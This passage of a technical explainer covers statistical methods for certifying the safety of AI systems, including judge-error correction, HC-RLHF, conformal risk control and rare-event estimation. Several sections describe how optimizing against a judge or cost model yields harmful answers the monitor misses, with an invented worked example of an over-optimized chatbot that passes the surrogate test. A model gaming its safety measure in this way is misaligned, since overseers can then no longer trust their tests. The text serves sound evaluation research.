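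*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies such bounds to language models that solve school mathematics problems. After no failures in a million trials, it gives an upper bound of 5.3 in a million at 99.5 percent confidence. The 3/n rule, which corresponds to 95 percent confidence, would give 3 in a million, so the extra confidence less than doubles the bound. On one type of problem, two models with nearly perfect scores failed 0.025 and 0.061 percent of the time, a difference that a test of a thousand problems could not reveal.

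Failing such a test proves less than passing it, because a robot that meets the limit can still fail. A robot with a true violation rate of one in a million trips, a tenth of the limit, has a 26 percent chance of at least one violation in 300,000 trips. After a single violation, the developers have not shown compliance, but they may only need more trips to do so. If the requirement is that violations never happen, one genuine violation shows that the robot has failed it, although no number of clean trips can prove that the robot meets it.

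### When the judge makes mistakes

When developers test a chatbot, they often use another language model to judge whether each answer is harmful. Suppose this judge detects 60 percent of harmful answers and flags none in a test of 3,000. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the share of flagged answers, so the share of harmful answers could be as high as 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17 percent.

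Judges also raise false alarms. If t is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and f the share of harmless ones, then

harm rate = (flagged share − f)/(t − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. People label a sample of answers that the judge has also scored, to estimate t and f. The confidence interval includes the uncertainty from both samples.

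When harm is rare, the estimated harm rate depends almost entirely on f. With t at 60 percent, f at 4 percent and a flagged share of 5 percent, the estimate is 1.8 percent. If f is really 4.5 percent, the harm rate is 0.9 percent, and if f is 5 percent, it is zero.

Developers could instead measure harm directly with the same number of human labels, without the judge. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is 95 percent accurate on both harmful and harmless answers reduces the variance of the estimate only if the harm rate is between about 6 and 94 percent. At a harm rate of 1 percent, the judge must be slightly more than 99 percent accurate to reduce it. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots, was accurate enough to help, though one was accurate enough on another benchmark.

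Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test. They convert a limit α on harm into a limit of f + (t − f)α on the flagged share, then subtract a margin for the uncertainty in the estimates. For the judge above and a harm limit of 1 percent, the converted limit is 4.56 percent, only slightly above the 4 percent that a harmless chatbot would get. If the developers estimate f from 1,000 harmless answers and the judge scores 10,000, the margin is about 1.1 points, and a harmless chatbot would fail about four times in five. Even with unlimited judge scores, they would need more than 3,000 human labels to give it an even chance of passing. With direct human review, 300 answers with no harm found would be enough to pass. The judge is more useful at high limits, such as the 25 percent in Feng and colleagues' main illustration.

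The margin has a flaw when errors are rare. If the labeled sample contains no false alarms, the formula treats f as known to be exactly zero. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one correct and one incorrect judgment to each count.

The labeled sample can also bias the estimate if its share of harmful answers differs from the test's. *Prediction-powered inference*, a popular alternative, takes the share of answers the judge flags and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the sample. If half of the labeled answers are harmful, people flag 50 percent and this judge flags 32 percent, a difference of 18 points. For a new chatbot with a harm rate of 1 percent, the method would then report about 23 percent. The formula above still gives 1 percent if t and f have not changed.

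Training against a judge is likely to change the judge's error rates, because it favors harmful answers that the judge misses. Developers should therefore label answers from the model they are testing, not from an earlier one.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that human labels also contain errors, so the estimated t and f describe agreement with the labelers rather than with the truth. Developers can correct for this if they know the labelers' error rates and if the labelers and the judge make mistakes independently. Independence is doubtful when the same reassuring tone misleads both.

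### Training with a margin, then testing

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a statistical test to Safe RLHF. The resulting method, HC-RLHF, follows the *Seldonian framework*, which requires that the probability of an algorithm returning an unacceptable system be at most δ and allows the algorithm to return nothing.

1. The algorithm divides the prompts into a training set and a held-out safety set.
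2. It trains the model for helpfulness while requiring the average cost, plus a margin, to stay below a threshold τ. The margin grows with the spread of the costs.
3. The trained model answers the m held-out prompts. From the average cost and its standard deviation s, the algorithm computes an upper bound, average + k · s/√m, where k comes from Student's t-distribution.
4. If the bound is at most τ, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found".

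The guarantee comes from the held-out test, so it doesn't depend on how well training went. The margin makes passing more likely, because a model whose true average cost is exactly τ passes only 10 percent of the time when δ = 0.1.

In the main check of its guarantee, HC-RLHF trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 30 times at δ = 0.1, and every returned model met the limit on a large separate dataset. With 30 independent trials and no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5 percent, just under the 10 percent that δ allows. But the trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

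Another experiment ran HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF once at each of five thresholds. HC-RLHF met them all, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. When GPT-4 compared their answers to 100 new prompts, it rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties.

HC-RLHF's guarantee covers only the average of a learned cost, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. The cost's zero point also has no fixed meaning, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons between answers, without Safe RLHF's extra terms for safe and harmful labels. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the comparisons unchanged but could turn a pass at τ = 0 into a failure. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, and that the average cost is approximately normally distributed.

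Developers could keep the procedure and replace the learned cost with reviewers' yes-or-no verdicts. A pass would then limit the violation rate itself.

### Choosing among many settings

Suppose the robot stops when the crowd probability reported by its people counter exceeds a threshold, and the developers test 20 thresholds. Suppose also that all 20 violate the specification, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives this formula and notes that the chance approaches 1 as the number of tests grows.

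*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this. For each setting, the method computes a p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if the setting's risk exceeded the limit α. It then accepts a group of settings such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted setting meets the limit. Developers can use the same data to pick the accepted setting that delivers the most parcels. If no setting passes, the method returns none.

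The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of settings. For clean test runs, testing 20 settings changes the bound from 3/n to about 6/n, so matching the original bound takes only about twice as much data. A fixed-sequence test avoids this increase. Developers must choose the order of the settings before they see the data, starting with the one they expect to be safest. They test each setting in turn at the full δ and stop at the first one that fails. An unsafe setting can be accepted only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

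*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a weaker guarantee than *Learn then Test* but needs less data. When each of n test cases either violates the requirement or doesn't, developers choose the least cautious setting for which (violations + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the limit α. With 99 trips and a limit of 5 percent, this allows four violations, while a *Learn then Test* check at 95 percent confidence would allow one.

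Conformal risk control limits the violation rate only on average over all the samples the developers might have drawn. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) stresses that the limit may not hold for the sample they actually have. In the robot example, if the threshold can vary continuously, the true violation rate exceeds 5 percent for about 44 percent of possible samples.

The method also requires that greater caution never causes a new violation. Under the delivery robot's specification, it is a violation when a crowd gathers around a stationary robot, so a setting that makes the robot stop more often could increase violations. *Learn then Test* doesn't need this condition.

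The setting often controls how many answers a chatbot withholds. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) gives the minimum share it must withhold as (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the harmful share of all answers and α is the largest harmful share allowed among released answers. Reducing the harmful share from 10 percent to 1 percent means withholding at least 9.1 percent of all answers, even with a perfect detector.

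### Reusing a test

None of these corrections makes it valid to rerun the same test after developers have studied the failures and changed the system. Suppose a chatbot gives 75 harmful answers to 3,000 test prompts, and the developers train it to refuse those 75 prompts. It now has no failures on the test, and the 3/n rule suggests a harm rate below 0.1 percent. On new prompts, the rate could still be close to 2.5 percent.

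*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that repeated use can easily overfit a system to its test data, and proposes a method that makes limited reuse safe. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses the simpler rule of freezing each candidate before drawing a fresh test sample and dividing the total error probability among the candidates. If the number of rounds is unknown, developers could allow an error probability of 2.5 percent in the first, 1.25 percent in the second and so on, halving it each round so that the total never exceeds 5 percent.

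Picking the most heavily optimized policy that still looks safe causes a similar bias, because it favors policies whose risk the data happen to understate. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by starting from a policy known to be safe. The method limits how many times more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one, and it uses data from the safe policy to choose this limit. If a safe chatbot gives harmful answers once in a million and the limit is 10, the new chatbot gives them at most ten times in a million. A KL penalty doesn't provide this protection, because it limits only the average difference between the policies. The guarantee for the chosen limit again holds on average over possible samples, and it assumes that the environment stays the same.

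### Estimating rare failures

When direct sampling would take too long, developers can sample from a modified model that fails more often and correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make a model less safe by adding a vector to its internal activations, then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If half of the modified model's answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the estimated harm rate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. They could estimate probabilities of this size from 500 samples.

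In another test, five small models were asked 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the questions. After 10,000 random samples per question, 74 percent of the questions had received at least one harmful answer. The 74 percent figure is very sensitive to false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would, on average, flag at least one answer for 63 percent of the questions even if the model were harmless.

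The method needs access to the model's weights. It can also miss kinds of harm that the modified model rarely produces, and each estimate applies to one exact wording. For one question to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹², but it rose to 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the paraphrase, out of 25, that was most likely to produce one.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often rare failures occur across many prompts, without access to the model's weights. They use steps toward worse behavior, like the robot's steps toward a crowd. With as few as 200 model runs, they estimated how often models produce extremely long answers. They warn that, because their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, the results can be used to compare models but do not show how often users would see such failures.

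### What a pass and a failure prove

An adversarial search looks for failures wherever they are easiest to find. It can quickly disprove a claim that a system never fails, but it can't estimate the probability of failure in use, because the inputs it tries are not a random sample of real ones. A search that finds nothing may have been too weak, like the attacks that failed on image classifiers trained with fuzzy logics. Formal verification covers every permitted input, but only for networks and specifications that a verifier can handle.

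| Method | What a pass proves | What a failure proves |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | The violation rate on such inputs is below the limit, at the stated confidence | Compliance is unproven; a violation refutes "never" |
| HC-RLHF's safety test | The average learned cost is below the threshold, at the stated confidence | Compliance with the cost limit is unproven |
| *Learn then Test* | All accepted settings meet the limit, at the stated confidence | The data do not support any rejected setting |
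| Conformal risk control | The rate meets the limit on average over possible samples | No available setting meets the adjusted limit on this sample |
| Rare-event estimation | The estimated rate is low for the chosen inputs and judge | The estimated rate is high, if the judge is right |
| Adversarial search | This search found no violation | A confirmed violation exists; its frequency is unknown |
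| Formal verification | No permitted input violates the written specification | A counterexample refutes the specification; a timeout proves nothing |

### Should developers train on their best measure?

A good measure of harm could improve training or serve as the final test. Training on the measure may produce more systems that meet the specification, but it also teaches those that don't to pass the test.

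Suppose that without training on the measure, half of all training runs produce a model that meets the specification. Of these models, 90 percent pass the measure, as do 20 percent of the others. Developers discard the 45 percent of runs that fail, and 82 percent (0.45/0.55) of the remaining models meet the specification. If developers train on the measure instead, perhaps 80 percent of runs produce a model that meets the specification, but 99 percent of good models and 95 percent of bad ones now pass. Developers discard only 2 percent of runs, and about 81 percent of the remaining models meet the specification.

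The two approaches do equally well here, and small changes would make one or the other better. If training on the measure raised the success rate to 90 percent, about 90 percent of passing models would be good; if it raised the rate only to 60 percent, about 61 percent would be good. The developers cannot tell which case they are in, because nearly every model passes in both. Holding out the measure lets them find out whether their training method works.

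When a mistake would have serious consequences, the safest approach is to train with one measure, such as a cost model, and run the final test with another, such as human reviewers. The two measures should share as few errors as possible, because training on one makes the other less reliable as a test to the extent that their errors overlap.

Retraining until a model passes a held-out measure defeats the purpose of holding it out. If each retrained model is bad but has a 20 percent chance of passing, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of five will pass. After a failure, looking for what is wrong with the training method makes more sense than repeating it with a new random seed.

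### When real inputs differ from the test

All the sampling methods assume that real inputs resemble the test inputs. A robot that completes 300,000 test trips without a violation, and meets a parade on one trip in 2,000, has met about 150 parades. By the 3/n rule, its violation rate at parades could still be 2 percent. If the robot then meets parades on a tenth of its trips during a festival, its overall violation rate could reach 0.2 percent, 200 times the limit of one in 100,000.

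*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* bounds how much a change in inputs can weaken the guarantee from conformal risk control. The guaranteed rate rises by at most the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the old and new inputs. If the original limit is 0.1 percent, a distance of 1 percent raises the guaranteed rate to 1.1 percent.

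*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested how well thresholds for withholding answers limit risk when questions become harder. With a single threshold, the risk exceeded its limit in 31 to 39 percent of trials, while separate thresholds for groups of questions kept the risk at or near the limit. But in another comparison, setting separate thresholds by subject and difficulty cut the share of questions answered from 85 to 48 percent.

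Kotte took thresholds set on one dataset and applied them to another, where the model's error rate was above the target. The error rate among released answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor that received the correct label for every answer certified none of the 16. Developers can therefore detect such a shift after deployment, but only if they keep labeling new cases, including answers that the system withheld.

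### A worked protocol

Developers can measure the surrogate gap by testing the same trained models against both the surrogate and the specification. The example below uses a chatbot and invented results.

1. Before training, the developers write down both verdicts. The specification allows at most 5 percent harmful answers on recent user prompts, as judged by a majority of three reviewers. The surrogate accepts a model if the cost model flags at most 5 percent of its answers.
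2. They prepare four models: one without safety training, one with light training, one with the planned amount, and one optimized much harder against the cost model than they would ever release.
3. They freeze all four, draw 1,000 fresh prompts, and have every model answer each prompt.
4. The reviewers label all 4,000 answers in random order, without seeing the cost scores or which model wrote each answer.
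5. To keep the total chance of a false pass below 5 percent, each model gets a quarter of it. A model then passes if at most 34 of its 1,000 answers are harmful.

| Safety training | Flagged by cost model | Harmful | Harmful and flagged | Surrogate | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 100 | 70 | fail | fail |
| Light | 70 | 30 | 20 | fail | pass |
| Planned | 40 | 25 | 15 | pass | pass |
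| Hardest | 10 | 80 | 5 | pass | fail |

The surrogate wrongly rejects the lightly trained model because of false alarms. It wrongly accepts the hardest-trained model, giving it the best score of the four even though 8 percent of that model's answers are harmful. The cost model flags 60 percent of the planned model's harmful answers but only 6 percent of the hardest-trained model's. Correcting the hardest-trained model's flagged share with the cost model's error rates on the planned model would give an estimated harm rate below zero.

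If the developers had tested only the planned model, they would have seen the two verdicts agree. The results for the hardest-trained model show why they should not extend training or choose between models by cost score alone. They can release the planned model on these results, but if they change it further, they need to test it again on new prompts. They should also run an adversarial search on it, since a random sample of prompts gives little evidence of how it behaves with users who look for weaknesses.

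With only one run at each level, a difference between levels could come from optimization or from ordinary variation between runs. Three runs per level would lower the number of harmful answers allowed per model only from 34 to 32, but reviewers would have to read 12,000 answers. Under a stricter limit of one harmful answer in a thousand, each of four models would have to give about 4,400 answers with none harmful, or about 17,500 in total.
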